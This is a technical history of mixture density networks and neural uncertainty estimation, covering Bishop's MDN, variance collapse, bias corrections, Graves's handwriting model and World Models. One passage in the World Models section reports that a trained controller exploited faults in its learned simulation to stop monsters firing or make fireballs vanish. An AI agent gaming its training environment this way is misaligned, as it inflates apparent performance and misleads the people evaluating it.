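The loss was three years old when Bishop used it. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained several small "expert" networks together with a "gating" network that gave each expert a probability $p_i$ for each input. With $o_i$ for the output of expert $i$, they minimised

$$E=-\ln\sum_i p_i\,\exp\left(-\tfrac12\lVert y-o_i\rVert^2\right)$$

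This loss is the same as the MDN loss with every width fixed at 1, apart from a constant. Jacobs and colleagues suggested that the widths could also depend on the input, but had not tried it. Bishop acknowledged that the two losses were formally equivalent.

Unlike Bishop, Jacobs and colleagues wanted to divide a task among networks, because one network trained on several subtasks learns slowly when progress on one disturbs the others. Earlier systems compared the target with a weighted blend of all the experts' outputs, so each expert had to correct the error left by the rest. With the mixture loss, each expert is trained to produce the whole answer, and the one that fits best learns fastest. On a task of telling four vowels apart, Jacobs and colleagues found that systems of four or eight experts needed about 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for ordinary networks.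 All of them classified 90% of the test examples correctly. Jacobs and colleagues compared learning speed and accuracy but did not test the mixture as a probability distribution. Bishop wanted the distribution itself, and used a single network to produce all of its parameters.

### Getting a single answer from the distribution

A user who needs one number can take the mean of the mixture. The mean and variance are

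$$\bar\mu(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\mu_i,\qquad s^2(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\left(\sigma_i^2+\lVert\mu_i-\bar\mu\rVert^2\right)$$

where the variance formula is for a single target. It adds the average variance within the components to the spread between their centres, which are 0.01 and 1 in the opening example. The mean is what a network trained with squared error would predict, so it has the same weakness when there are several valid answers.

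The *highest peak* of the density is another choice. Finding it exactly requires a numerical search, but if the components hardly overlap, it is close to the centre of the component with the largest $\alpha_i/\sigma_i^c$. Bishop's third option was the *most probable branch*, the centre of the component with the largest weight $\alpha_i$. If one component has weight 0.2 and width 0.01, and another has weight 0.8 and width 0.1, the first has a peak two and a half times as high but contains a fifth of the probability, so the two options select different components. Bishop noted that when sparse data make the widths too small, the most probable branch is less affected than the highest peak.

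Squared error is a poor way to compare these choices. In the opening example, always predicting 0 gives an RMSE of 1.00, while always predicting 1 gives 1.42, even though it is almost exactly right half of the time. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the RMSE of the component centre closest to the target. But this uses the target to choose the prediction, so the result is not comparable with the RMSE of an ordinary network, which predicts a single value without using the target.

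### A curve read in both directions

Bishop's first experiment used a curve with known noise:

$$x=t+0.3\sin(2\pi t)+\varepsilon$$

with $\varepsilon$ uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. He generated 1,000 points at equal steps of $t$ from 0 to 1. Predicting $x$ from $t$ is the forward problem, and an ordinary network with five hidden units solved it easily, whatever its starting weights.

The inverse problem uses the same points to predict $t$ from $x$. The noise-free curve doubles back, so each $x$ between about 0.41 and 0.59 has three solutions. Squared-error networks fit the data very poorly, even in the best result Bishop obtained after careful tuning. At $x=0.35$, for example, the noise allows values of $t$ from 0.09 to 0.18 and from 0.56 to 0.75. The average $t$ at this $x$ is 0.49, which lies between the two ranges.

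The MDN had three components and nine outputs. Bishop's text gives it 20 hidden units, but a figure caption gives it five. At $x=0.2$ and $x=0.8$ only one component had a substantial weight, while at $x=0.5$ all three had similar weights. The centres and widths are continuous functions of the input, so the network varies the number of branches by changing the components' weights. Predictions from the most probable branch jumped between branches but stayed well within the data. Where only one answer was possible, the mean of the mixture was more accurate than the squared-error network, probably because the squared-error network had to fit the whole curve at once.

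Bishop judged the predicted density by plotting it, and reported that the MDN had correctly found three peaks at $x=0.5$. The noise-free curve does have three solutions there, at about 0.21, 0.50 and 0.79, but the conditional density has no peaks. With noise, $t$ can take any value for which the curve lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The curve turns back at 0.593 and again at 0.407, so it stays in this range from $t=0.15$ to $t=0.85$. Because $t$ and the noise are both uniform, the true density is flat over that interval. The three peaks probably come from approximating a flat density with three Gaussians. The MDN was a great improvement on the single curve, but its good-looking plot was weak evidence that the probabilities were right. Average NLL or coverage on new points would have been a stronger test.

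The plots also came from a single successful run. Hjorth (1999), in *Regularisation of Mixture Density Networks*, repeated the experiment with 300 training points and Gaussian noise. To score a predicted $t$, he put it back through the known curve and measured the error in $x$. With 15 hidden units and three components, one set of random starting weights gave an error of 0.00060 and another gave 0.01158, almost twenty times as much. He tried only three sets of weights, so the typical variation is uncertain, but a single run is not a reliable guide to the method. Hjorth also recommended grouping the training targets into clusters and starting the component centres there, so that they begin apart.

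### The robot arm

The second experiment was a simulated arm with two links of lengths 0.8 and 0.2. The joint angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ determine the position of the hand:

$$x_1=0.8\cos\theta_1-0.2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2),\qquad x_2=0.8\sin\theta_1-0.2\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

The network had to find angles that put the hand at a given position. In part of the arm's range there are two solutions, one with the elbow up and one with it down. For a point 0.9 from the base, $\theta_2$ can be about 114° or 246°. The average is 180°, which straightens the arm and puts the hand 1.0 from the base. In the region with two solutions, the squared-error network made this mistake and put the hand at the outer edge of the arm's reach.

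Bishop trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random pairs of angles and tested them on another 1,000. He tried squared-error networks with 5 to 30 hidden units and MDNs with two components. To score a prediction, he calculated where the predicted angles would put the hand and measured the distance from the requested position. The root mean square of this distance was 0.0578 for the best squared-error network and 0.0053 for the best MDN. He also used the test points to decide which weights to keep during training, so both errors are somewhat too low, but this can hardly account for an elevenfold difference.

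The positioning error depends on the component centres and on which branch the user selects, but not on how well the widths match the errors. The data also had no noise, so the true distribution at any position consists of one or two exact points, and the ideal width is zero. As in Nix and Weigend's laser series, the predicted widths could only reflect the network's own misfit. Even with unlimited data, a better fit would always allow narrower widths and a lower loss.

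### Collapse of a single component

A mixture's loss can also have no lower bound on noisy data. Améndola, Drton and Sturmfels (2015), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimates for Gaussian Mixtures Are Transcendental*, give a short proof for mixtures without inputs. In the proof, one component is centred exactly on a data point and its width $\sigma$ shrinks. Its density at that point is about $0.4/\sigma$, so every tenfold reduction in $\sigma$ lowers the loss there by 2.3. A second component of ordinary width covers all the other points, so their losses stay below a fixed limit. The total loss therefore falls without limit, so no set of parameters is best. Babu (2022), in *A note on maximum likelihood estimation for mixture models*, warns that practitioners often run standard software without checking whether the maximum they want exists.

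A single Gaussian fitted to several different values does not collapse onto one of them, because narrowing it around that value makes the others extremely improbable. A mean-variance network can collapse onto a target it fits exactly, but a very small variance then produces a large loss at similar inputs whose targets the mean misses. In an MDN the other components limit this loss, so one component can collapse onto a few targets even if the network is far too small to fit the whole training set.

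Bishop wrote that exponential widths avoid variances of zero. They rule out exactly zero but allow any positive width. When a component's centre sits on the target, the gradient for its width output $z_i^\sigma$ is $\gamma_i c$, where $\gamma_i$ is the component's responsibility and $c$ is the number of target variables. With one target variable and a responsibility close to 1, each gradient step on that example lowers $z_i^\sigma$ by about the learning rate, no matter how narrow the component already is. Hjorth wrote more carefully that the exponential "discourages" the variance from going to zero.

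Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, measured how often this happens in a large system. They predicted how long people would watch short videos, using 282 million records from a commercial platform. An exponential distribution described quick skips, and several Gaussians described longer viewing. They counted a Gaussian as collapsed if its standard deviation was below 0.001 in units of 180 seconds, or 0.18 seconds. The table compares an earlier network of this type, called EGMN, with their redesign, which had evenly spaced starting centres among other changes:

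| Share of Gaussians collapsed | 3 Gaussians | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGMN | 8.95% | 9.73% | 12.24% | 12.69% |
| Redesigned network | 0% | 0% | 11.07% | 47.88% |
| Redesigned network with variance penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty compares each component's variance with the variance of watch times for videos of similar length. With twelve Gaussians and the weight they chose, the penalty is in theory too weak to prevent collapse, because as a component centred exactly on a target narrows, the penalty rises only 1/120 as fast as the NLL falls. It still removed every case they could detect. This is plausible because a network cannot easily narrow a component for one record without also narrowing it for similar records, where the penalty still applies but the centre misses the target.

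### How many components, and how much data

The user has to choose the number of components, $m$, before training. Bishop advised using at least as many components as the problem has branches. He expected extra ones to do little harm, because the network could give them negligible weights or merge them with others. On his curve, five components gave almost the same result as three. In earlier work by Jacobs and colleagues, only two or three of the four or eight experts ended up with a noticeable weight.

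The watch-time results support Bishop's expectation for point predictions only. With the mean of the distribution as the score, the redesigned network ordered 71.9% of pairs of viewings correctly with three Gaussians and 71.6% with twelve, although almost half of the twelve had collapsed. A user could not have detected the collapse from the ranking alone. Gulevskaia and colleagues also declined to choose models by NLL, even though it is the method's training loss, because collapse made it unreliable.

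Having enough components does not ensure that training uses them. Chen and colleagues tested an MDN with two components on two mirrored sine waves, with each target equally likely to come from either wave. They measured the entropy of the predicted weights, which is 0.693 if the components have equal weight and 0 if one has all the weight. Over five runs at each of three learning rates, ordinary NLL training gave averages of 0.416, 0.555 and 0.413, with standard deviations of 0.38, 0.31 and 0.38. These are almost exactly the values that would result if the components had equal weight in three, four and three of the five runs, and one component had all the weight in the rest. In the failed run they plotted, a single wide Gaussian covered both waves, describing the data as poorly as a mean-variance network would. Part of their remedy was to multiply the gradient for each component's centre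 by the component's variance and divide it by its weight, which speeds up wide components stuck between branches. With the remedy, the average entropy was 0.693 at every learning rate.

Poor solutions of this kind can come from the likelihood as well as from the network. Améndola and colleagues constructed datasets of $K$ well-separated pairs of points and proved that the likelihood of a two-Gaussian mixture has at least $K$ stationary points on them, one for each pair. The solution that gradient descent reaches can therefore depend heavily on where it starts. In the watch-time system, replacing the evenly spaced starting centres reduced the share of correctly ordered pairs from 71.9% to 68.4%, the largest drop from any single change that Gulevskaia and colleagues tested.

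Bishop stated that an MDN with enough components and hidden units can approximate any conditional density as closely as desired. This means that suitable network weights exist, but training may not find them, and a finite dataset may not contain enough information to identify them. A particular input may have only a handful of nearby targets, which can be compatible with a flat density, three narrow peaks or one wide peak. Beyond the range of the data there are no targets at all, and when Hjorth plotted the centres of a trained MDN there, they continued as smooth curves. The mixture weights and widths, like Nix and Weigend's variance output, do not measure how uncertain those curves are.

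## 1995 to 1999: why maximum likelihood underestimates the noise, and the first corrections

Nix and Weigend swapped the halves of their data because a network's errors on its own training targets underestimate the noise. For a linear model, an exact formula gives the size of this underestimate and shows that prediction intervals need two separate corrections.

### The bias in a linear model

Suppose that $N$ targets equal a true function plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that a linear model with $k$ weights can represent this function exactly. Least squares replaces the vector of targets $y$ by its projection $Hy$ onto the $k$-dimensional space of fits that the model can produce. The projection leaves the true function unchanged, so the training errors are $(I-H)\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the vector of noise values. The trace of $H$ is $k$, and therefore

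$$\frac1N\,\mathbb E\lVert(I-H)\varepsilon\rVert^2=\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac kN\Big)$$

Fresh targets at the same inputs have new noise $\varepsilon'$, which is independent of the noise in the fit. Their errors are $\varepsilon'-H\varepsilon$, so

$$\frac1N\,\mathbb E\lVert\varepsilon'-H\varepsilon\rVert^2=\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac kN\Big)$$

A lecture by Abu-Mostafa presents the two results together, and the University of Toronto's *Some notes on bias-variance trade-off* (2010) derives the second. The fit absorbs the noise in $k$ of the $N$ directions, which reduces the training errors and increases the errors on fresh targets.

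With $N=100$ and $k=20$, the average squared error is $0.8\sigma^2$ on the training data and $1.2\sigma^2$ on fresh data. A nominal 95% interval built from the training errors extends $1.96\sqrt{0.8}\,\sigma=1.75\sigma$ on either side of the prediction, but fresh errors have a standard deviation of $1.10\sigma$. If the noise is Gaussian and the error variance is about the same at every input, the interval covers 89% of fresh targets.

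Dividing the sum of squared training errors by $N-k$ instead of $N$ gives an unbiased estimate of $\sigma^2$. But intervals based on $\sigma^2$ alone are still too narrow, because they leave out the uncertainty about the mean, which averages $\sigma^2k/N$. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for $N=100$:

| Weights $k$ | Training error | Error on fresh targets | Coverage using training error | Coverage using the true $\sigma^2$ |
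|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.95\sigma^2$ | $1.05\sigma^2$ | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| 20 | $0.80\sigma^2$ | $1.20\sigma^2$ | 89.0% | 92.6% |
| 50 | $0.50\sigma^2$ | $1.50\sigma^2$ | 74.2% | 89.0% |
| 80 | $0.20\sigma^2$ | $1.80\sigma^2$ | 48.6% | 85.6% |

Errors at new inputs are larger still. If the inputs are Gaussian, the average squared error there is $\sigma^2\big(1+k/(N-k-1)\big)$, which is $1.25\sigma^2$ for 20 weights and $5.2\sigma^2$ for 80. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (Luo and Zhu, 2025) describes how the gap between training and test error peaks around the point where a model has just enough capacity to fit every target exactly. At that point the training errors are zero, so they give no information about the size of the noise.

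A neural network is not linear in its weights, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) keeps the weights from varying freely. *The Effective Number of Parameters*, a paper by Moody from the early 1990s, showed that the gap is still approximately $2\sigma^2k/N$ if an effective number of weights replaces $k$. Stronger weight decay lowers this number. In simulations with training sets of 50 points, the formula matched the measured gap to within experimental error.

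Moody's formula gives one average gap, but correcting a variance output requires the shortfall at each input. In the linear model, the expected squared training error at point $i$ is $\sigma^2(1-h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the $i$th diagonal entry of $H$. For a straight line fitted to ten evenly spaced points, $h_i$ is 0.35 at the ends and 0.10 in the middle. The squared errors therefore average $0.65\sigma^2$ at the ends and $0.90\sigma^2$ in the middle, even though the noise is the same everywhere. A variance output trained on these errors would give its lowest variance at the ends, where the line's predictions are least reliable.

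### Bishop and Qazaz: averaging over the weights of the mean

Bishop and Qazaz, in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, presented in 1996, traced the bias to estimating the noise from a single fitted mean. They began with $N$ numbers $z_n$ from one Gaussian. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean $\bar z$, and the expected value of this estimate is $(N-1)/N$ times the true variance. The Bayesian alternative is to average the likelihood over all possible means before choosing the variance:

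$$\int p(D\,|\,\mu,\sigma^2)\,d\mu\;\propto\;(\sigma^2)^{-(N-1)/2}\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_n(z_n-\bar z)^2\Big)$$

The maximum is now at $\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_n(z_n-\bar z)^2$, which is unbiased.

For regression, Bishop and Qazaz used one network for the mean and another for the logarithm of the inverse variance. Both were linear combinations of fixed functions of the input, so that the average over the mean's weights had an exact formula. Let $\phi_i$ be the vector of these functions at input $x_i$. Apart from constants and weight decay terms, the loss for the variance network is

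$$M=\sum_i\Big(\tfrac12\ln\sigma_i^2+\frac{r_i^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big)+\tfrac12\ln|A|,\qquad A=\sum_i\frac{\phi_i\phi_i^T}{\sigma_i^2}+\alpha I$$

where $r_i$ is the error of the best mean for the current variances and $\alpha$ is the strength of the weight decay on the mean. The sum is the usual Gaussian NLL, and the averaging adds only the term $\tfrac12\ln|A|$.

The effect of this term is easiest to see from the gradient. The inverse of $A$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights, so $v_i=\phi_i^TA^{-1}\phi_i$ is the variance of the predicted mean at $x_i$. Differentiating gives

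$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial\ln\sigma_i^2}=\frac{\sigma_i^2-(r_i^2+v_i)}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

The training target for the variance is $r_i^2+v_i$ here, whereas in Nix and Weigend's network it was $r_i^2$. With constant noise and no weight decay, $v_i=\sigma^2h_i$, which is exactly the amount by which the expected value of $r_i^2$ falls short of $\sigma^2$.

The extra term also prevents variance collapse. When the mean passes exactly through a target and $\sigma_i$ is already small, shrinking $\sigma_i$ further raises $\tfrac12\ln|A|$ almost as much as it lowers the NLL, so their sum barely decreases.

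Bishop and Qazaz tested their Bayesian method on a sine-shaped curve whose noise variance grew with $x^2$. They generated 100 datasets of ten points, trained on each in turn and tested on the other 99. They compared the method with maximum likelihood, which optimised both networks jointly with the same weight decay. Averaged over the datasets, maximum likelihood clearly underestimated the noise variance, and the Bayesian estimate was closer to the truth. The average NLL on test points was 1.38 for the Bayesian method and 17.1 for maximum likelihood, even after Bishop and Qazaz left out the most extreme maximum likelihood results.

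Fitting five weights for the mean and five for the variance to only ten points is a severe test. Under the linear formula, the average squared training error would be half the noise variance, and a few near-zero variances may still account for much of the 17.1. The experiment therefore shows that the correction works where the bias is large, but not how much it matters on ordinary datasets. The paper also gives no formula for the second correction, which adds the uncertainty about the mean to the predicted variance.

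### Heskes: bootstrap networks and left-out points

Heskes's *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, in the same 1997 conference volume, made both corrections without a Bayesian calculation. It used the *bootstrap*, which Paass (1992) had already applied to neural networks in *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*. The bootstrap imitates collecting new datasets by drawing $N$ examples from the existing data with replacement. Each resampled dataset leaves out about 37% of the examples, since $(1-1/N)^N\approx1/e$.

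Heskes trained one network on each bootstrap sample and stopped when its error on the left-out examples started to rise. With $B$ networks $o_b(x)$, the predicted mean and the variance due to uncertainty about it are

$$m(x)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}o_b(x),\qquad \sigma_m^2(x)=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(o_b(x)-m(x)\big)^2$$

A separate network then learns the noise variance $\chi^2(x)$ by minimising the Gaussian NLL. Its training data are the original examples, but the error on each example comes from the average of only those networks that had not trained on it. This uses every example without relying on training errors. From each squared error Heskes subtracted $\sigma_m^2(x)$, because errors on left-out examples contain the uncertainty about the mean as well as the noise. The total variance for a new target adds the two parts:

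$$s^2(x)=\sigma_m^2(x)+\chi^2(x)$$

Without the subtraction, the sum would include the uncertainty about the mean twice. The prediction interval is $m(x)\pm c\,s(x)$. The factor $c$ can come from a table of Student's $t$ distribution, or the user can choose it so that the intervals contain the intended share of the left-out targets.

The left-out examples are not completely new to the networks, because those examples were used to decide when to stop training. The networks' errors on them should therefore be slightly too small. But for any given example, only about nine of the 25 networks were trained without it, and an average of nine is less accurate than an average of 25.

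Heskes compared his method with a simpler one that used training errors and ignored the uncertainty about the mean. He trained 25 networks on 50 points from a curve with one input, with few of the points near the centre of the range. On 1,000 test points, intervals that should have contained 68% of the targets contained 65% with his method and 58% with the simpler one. He attributed the difference mainly to his use of errors on points left out of training. The variance between networks mattered most where data were scarce, near the centre and beyond the ends of the range. It widened his intervals there, while the simpler method's intervals hardly changed.

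Coverage was good, but Heskes wrote that both methods' estimates were far from the true noise variance. The noise network had only fifty squared errors to fit, enough to support just one hidden unit. Heskes also used only one training set, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Bootstrap networks can all make the same mistake, such as smoothing out a sharp peak, in which case their disagreement does not reveal the error. Heskes acknowledged this and pointed out that the noise network partly compensates, because shared errors also increase the errors on left-out examples, but this helps only where there are examples. His conclusion that the method could never severely overestimate its accuracy in regions without data was too strong, because nothing guarantees that the networks disagree there.

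### A comparison of the two corrections

In *Confidence Estimation Methods for Neural Networks*, Papadopoulos, Edwards and Murray (2000) compared maximum likelihood, the Bayesian method and Heskes's bootstrap on problems with several inputs. They added an estimate of the uncertainty about the mean to all three, so the difference between the first two came from the noise estimate. One problem was artificial, with five inputs, 120 training examples and 10,000 test examples. It had three versions, in which the training data were densest where the noise was low, average and high, respectively.

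The Bayesian method had better coverage than maximum likelihood when data were densest in regions of low or average noise, but almost no advantage when data were densest in the noisy region. This fits the linear analysis, in which the bias is largest where few examples determine the fit. The bootstrap intervals covered slightly too many targets on every dataset. Papadopoulos and colleagues expected that using more than 20 networks would improve this.

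Papadopoulos and colleagues also predicted how much sheets of paper would curl after manufacture, using 369 training examples and 185 test examples. Maximum likelihood and the Bayesian method performed similarly there, and letting the noise depend on the input hardly changed coverage. The Bayesian method took much longer to train, and they thought the faster methods might be more practical in a paper mill, where the model needs regular retraining.

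### Williams: covariances that depend on the input

With several targets, a network may also need to predict how their errors vary together. Errors in tomorrow's maximum and minimum temperatures, for example, may be strongly correlated in some weather and hardly at all in other weather. The covariance matrix $\Sigma(x)$ describes this, but a network can't output its entries freely, because most symmetric matrices are not valid covariance matrices. Williams (1995), in *Using Neural Networks to Model Conditional Multivariate Densities*, solved the problem by writing the inverse as

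$$\Sigma^{-1}=A^TA,\qquad \mathrm{NLL}=\tfrac12\lVert A(y-\mu)\rVert^2-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln a_{ii}+\text{constant}$$

where $A$ here is an upper triangular matrix, with zeros below its diagonal. The network outputs the entries above the diagonal directly and the diagonal entries $a_{ii}$ through an exponential. Every set of outputs then gives exactly one valid Gaussian. For $n$ targets the network needs $n(n+3)/2$ outputs including the means, or five for two targets.

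Williams controlled overfitting with a penalty that removes unnecessary weights. On a problem close to Nix and Weigend's synthetic one, with 1,000 examples, the penalty left 23 weights. He trained the mean and variance together from the start, instead of in their three phases, and judged his results significantly better than theirs, though he showed this only in plots. The linear formula suggests that the bias is small with so few weights. Estimating correlations took more data, and with two targets the estimated covariances became clearly worse below about 2,000 examples.

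### Hjorth and Nabney: fixing the components

In a mixture density network, one component can collapse onto a few targets. Hjorth and Nabney prevented this in 1999 by fixing the centres and widths of all components in advance. They spaced the centres evenly over the range of the targets and made each width about 0.67 times the spacing, so that neighbouring components merge into one smooth peak. The network learns only the mixture weights, so its output resembles a smoothed histogram whose bar heights depend on the input.

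To limit overfitting they added a weight decay term $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\sum_jw_j^2$ to the NLL, and set $\alpha$ with David MacKay's *evidence procedure*, which alternates between training the weights and updating

$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{\sum_jw_j^2},\qquad \gamma=\sum_a\frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a+\alpha}$$

Each $\lambda_a$ measures how strongly the data determine one direction in the space of weights. A well-determined direction adds almost 1 to $\gamma$ and a poorly determined one adds almost 0, so $\gamma$ is an effective number of weights, like Moody's. In regression with constant noise, the same procedure estimates the variance as $\sum_ir_i^2/(N-\gamma)$, which is the correction for linear regression with $\gamma$ in place of $k$.

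On Bishop's curve, the best networks of the new type had an average error of 0.00073, against 0.00458 for the best standard MDNs, but the two differed in both their components and their regularisation. A second experiment, which inferred wind direction at sea from satellite radar, isolated the effect of regularisation by giving both networks 36 fixed components and 25 hidden units. The most probable direction was within 20 degrees of the target for 56.3% of 1,000 test cases with the evidence procedure and 53.6% with early stopping. When Hjorth counted the better of the two most probable directions, both scored 72.2%. The evidence procedure therefore gave little extra accuracy here, though it didn't require setting aside data for validation, as early stopping does.

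Fixed components do not scale to several targets. Hjorth needed at least 100 of them for the robot arm's two joint angles and still did not match a standard MDN. In preliminary runs with adjustable components, the widths collapsed again, though less often with strong weight decay on the width outputs early in training. *Bayesian training of mixture density networks* (Hjorth and Nabney, 2000) extended the evidence procedure to adjustable components.

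### Which ideas returned

The Bayesian corrections did not become standard for large networks, probably because they required too much computation. They use a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for every weight. Hjorth's wind network had only 936 weights, yet calculating its matrix took about 50 minutes on a workstation of the time. A network with a million weights would need a matrix with $10^{12}$ entries. Weight decay remained in use, but users usually choose its strength on held-out data instead of by the evidence procedure.

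*Training Mixture Density Networks with full covariance matrices* (2020) derives the same triangular matrix form that Williams used, for every component of an MDN. Williams also anticipated deep ensembles in a footnote. To see how much his results depended on the local minimum that training reached, he trained 20 similar networks and combined them as an equally weighted mixture. The mixture's variance is the average predicted noise plus the disagreement between the means, the same two parts that Heskes added. Deep ensembles combine their networks in the same way, but usually without bootstrap samples, so the networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. In later mean-variance networks, researchers largely stopped learning the noise from examples that were not used to fit the mean, until variance collapse in much larger networks gave them a reason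 to return to it.

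## 2013 to 2026: mixture outputs in sequence generation, control and inference

From 2013, researchers also used mixture density networks to generate handwriting, simulated game scenes and robot movements. In each case, the program samples a value from the predictive distribution and acts on it. If that value falls between two valid options, every later step can go wrong.

### Graves's handwriting network

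A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps, called the *hidden state*. With a mixture output, it can also generate a sequence. The network takes the latest value and outputs a density for the next one. The program picks a component at random, with probabilities given by the mixture weights, draws a value from it, and feeds that value back as the next input. The training loss is the sum of the NLLs of all the steps, because the density of a whole sequence is the product of the densities of its steps.

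*Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) used a mixture output to model pen movements that 221 people had made on an electronic whiteboard. Each step consists of the pen's horizontal and vertical movement since the last point, plus a marker for lifting the pen. The network models the movement with 20 two-dimensional Gaussians. It has 121 outputs, made up of 20 weights, 40 centre coordinates, 40 widths, 20 correlations and the probability of lifting the pen. The correlations let a component stretch along the direction of a stroke, which Bishop's round components cannot do.

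An average letter takes more than 25 steps and an average line about 700. Graves also built a version that is given the text to write and processes it through a window that slides along the letters. The table shows results on validation data. The losses are negative because a density can exceed 1.

| Network | Average loss per line | Squared error per point |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | −1025.7 | 0.40 |
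| Three hidden layers | −1041.0 | 0.41 |
| Three layers, noise added to the weights in training | −1057.7 | 0.41 |
| Three layers, with the text | −1096.9 | 0.23 |
| Three layers, with the text and weight noise | −1128.2 | 0.23 |

Weight noise improved the predicted density but not the accuracy of the mean. Conditioning on the text improved both, probably because the text helps predict where the next stroke starts. At the ends of strokes, the network switched to different, much wider mixture components.

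These figures do not test calibration. Graves also trained on the official test set and used the validation data to decide when to stop, because he mainly wanted to generate convincing handwriting. In informal trials during his talks, audiences could not tell at least some samples from real handwriting. This shows the samples were plausible, but not that the network produced each style or mistake as often as people do.

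Many samples were hard to read, so Graves added a *bias* $b\ge0$ that makes each draw more predictable. With $z_i^\alpha$ and $z_i^\sigma$ for the network's outputs for the weight and width of component $i$, the formulas become

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp\big((1+b)z_i^\alpha\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((1+b)z_j^\alpha\big)},\qquad \sigma_i=\exp(z_i^\sigma-b)$$

Users raise the bias $b$ to sample from a narrower distribution than the one the network learned. With $b=1$, mixture weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06, and every width shrinks to 37%. Graves found that a bias of 0.15 gave a good balance between legibility and variety. A large bias makes all samples look as if they were written in the same neat, average hand.

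### World Models and the sampling temperature

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used the same kind of network to imitate video games. One network compresses each image to a short list of numbers, 32 for a car-racing game and 64 for a scene from Doom. A recurrent network with five Gaussian components predicts the next list from the current one, the player's action and its own hidden state. A very small third network, the controller, chooses the actions.

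Ha and Schmidhuber's parameter counts for the racing game match 480 outputs, with each of the 32 numbers having five components and each component having a weight, a centre and a width. Each number therefore has its own mixture, and the program draws it independently of the others. If a monster's decision to shoot should change several numbers together, those changes can be linked only through the hidden state.

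In the racing game, the controller drove on the real track, and adding the hidden state as an input raised its average score from 632 to 906. This shows that learning to predict the next image produced useful features. The experiment provides little evidence about the predicted probabilities, because it involved no sampling.

The Doom experiment relied on them much more. The player must dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the simulated game and then tested it in the real one. They controlled the simulation's randomness with a *temperature* $\tau$, which divides the outputs $z_i^\alpha$ and multiplies the widths by $\sqrt\tau$. At $\tau=1$ the program samples from the learned distribution. If two components have weights 0.8 and 0.2, the program picks the second about once in a million draws at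 $\tau=0.1$ and 23% of the time at $\tau=1.15$.

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, because the program almost never drew from the mixture components in which fireballs form. The controller therefore learned nothing about dodging, and it did slightly worse in the real game than random actions, which scored 210.

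The simulation also had faults that the controller could exploit. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish. Adding randomness to the simulation made these tricks less reliable. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case as an example of an agent optimising against the quirks of a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber had trained the simulation on 10,000 games played at random, and a controller that searches for high scores is likely to reach situations outside those games. The predicted widths give no protection in those situations, for the same reasons as with Nix and Weigend's network.

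The best temperature was above 1, but this does not show that the learned distributions were too narrow. Ha and Schmidhuber chose the temperature by the score in the real game, which can improve because the simulation is harder, not only because it is more accurate. They also applied a cutoff to the predicted chance of death in each step, ending the simulated game only when it exceeded 50%, so a 30% chance never killed the player.

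Ha and Schmidhuber argued that separate mixture components suit events such as whether a monster shoots. *How do Mixture Density RNNs Predict the Future?* (2019) found some support for this in a similar Doom model, where different components came to represent different random events and situations with different rules.

### Approximate posteriors for simulators

Many scientific models are simulators, programs that take parameters $\theta$, such as the birth and death rates of two animal species, and generate data $x$, such as population counts. Scientists want to find the *posterior*, the distribution of $\theta$ given the observed data $x_o$. Usually they cannot calculate the probability of the data for given parameters, so older methods run the simulator many times and keep the parameters whose output falls within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x_o$. A small $\epsilon$ rejects almost every run,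 and a large one makes the estimated posterior too wide.

Papamakarios and Murray (2016), in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*, treated this as an inverse problem of the kind Bishop had studied. They drew parameters from the *prior*, which describes what is known before seeing the data, ran the simulator on each draw, and trained an MDN to predict $\theta$ from $x$. With unlimited runs and a flexible enough network, the predictive distribution at $x_o$ is the exact posterior.

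Most draws from the prior are nowhere near plausible for $x_o$, so Papamakarios and Murray concentrated the runs in rounds. They fitted a single Gaussian, drew the next parameters from it, and repeated this until it settled. The final MDN then learned from parameters drawn from this *proposal* $\tilde p(\theta)$ instead of the prior $p(\theta)$, which they corrected for afterwards:

$$\hat p(\theta\,|\,x_o)\;\propto\;\frac{p(\theta)}{\tilde p(\theta)}\,q(\theta\,|\,x_o)$$

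where $q$ is the MDN's output. On a test problem with a known posterior, both versions came close to it, but the version with a proposal needed 1,800 runs instead of 10,000.

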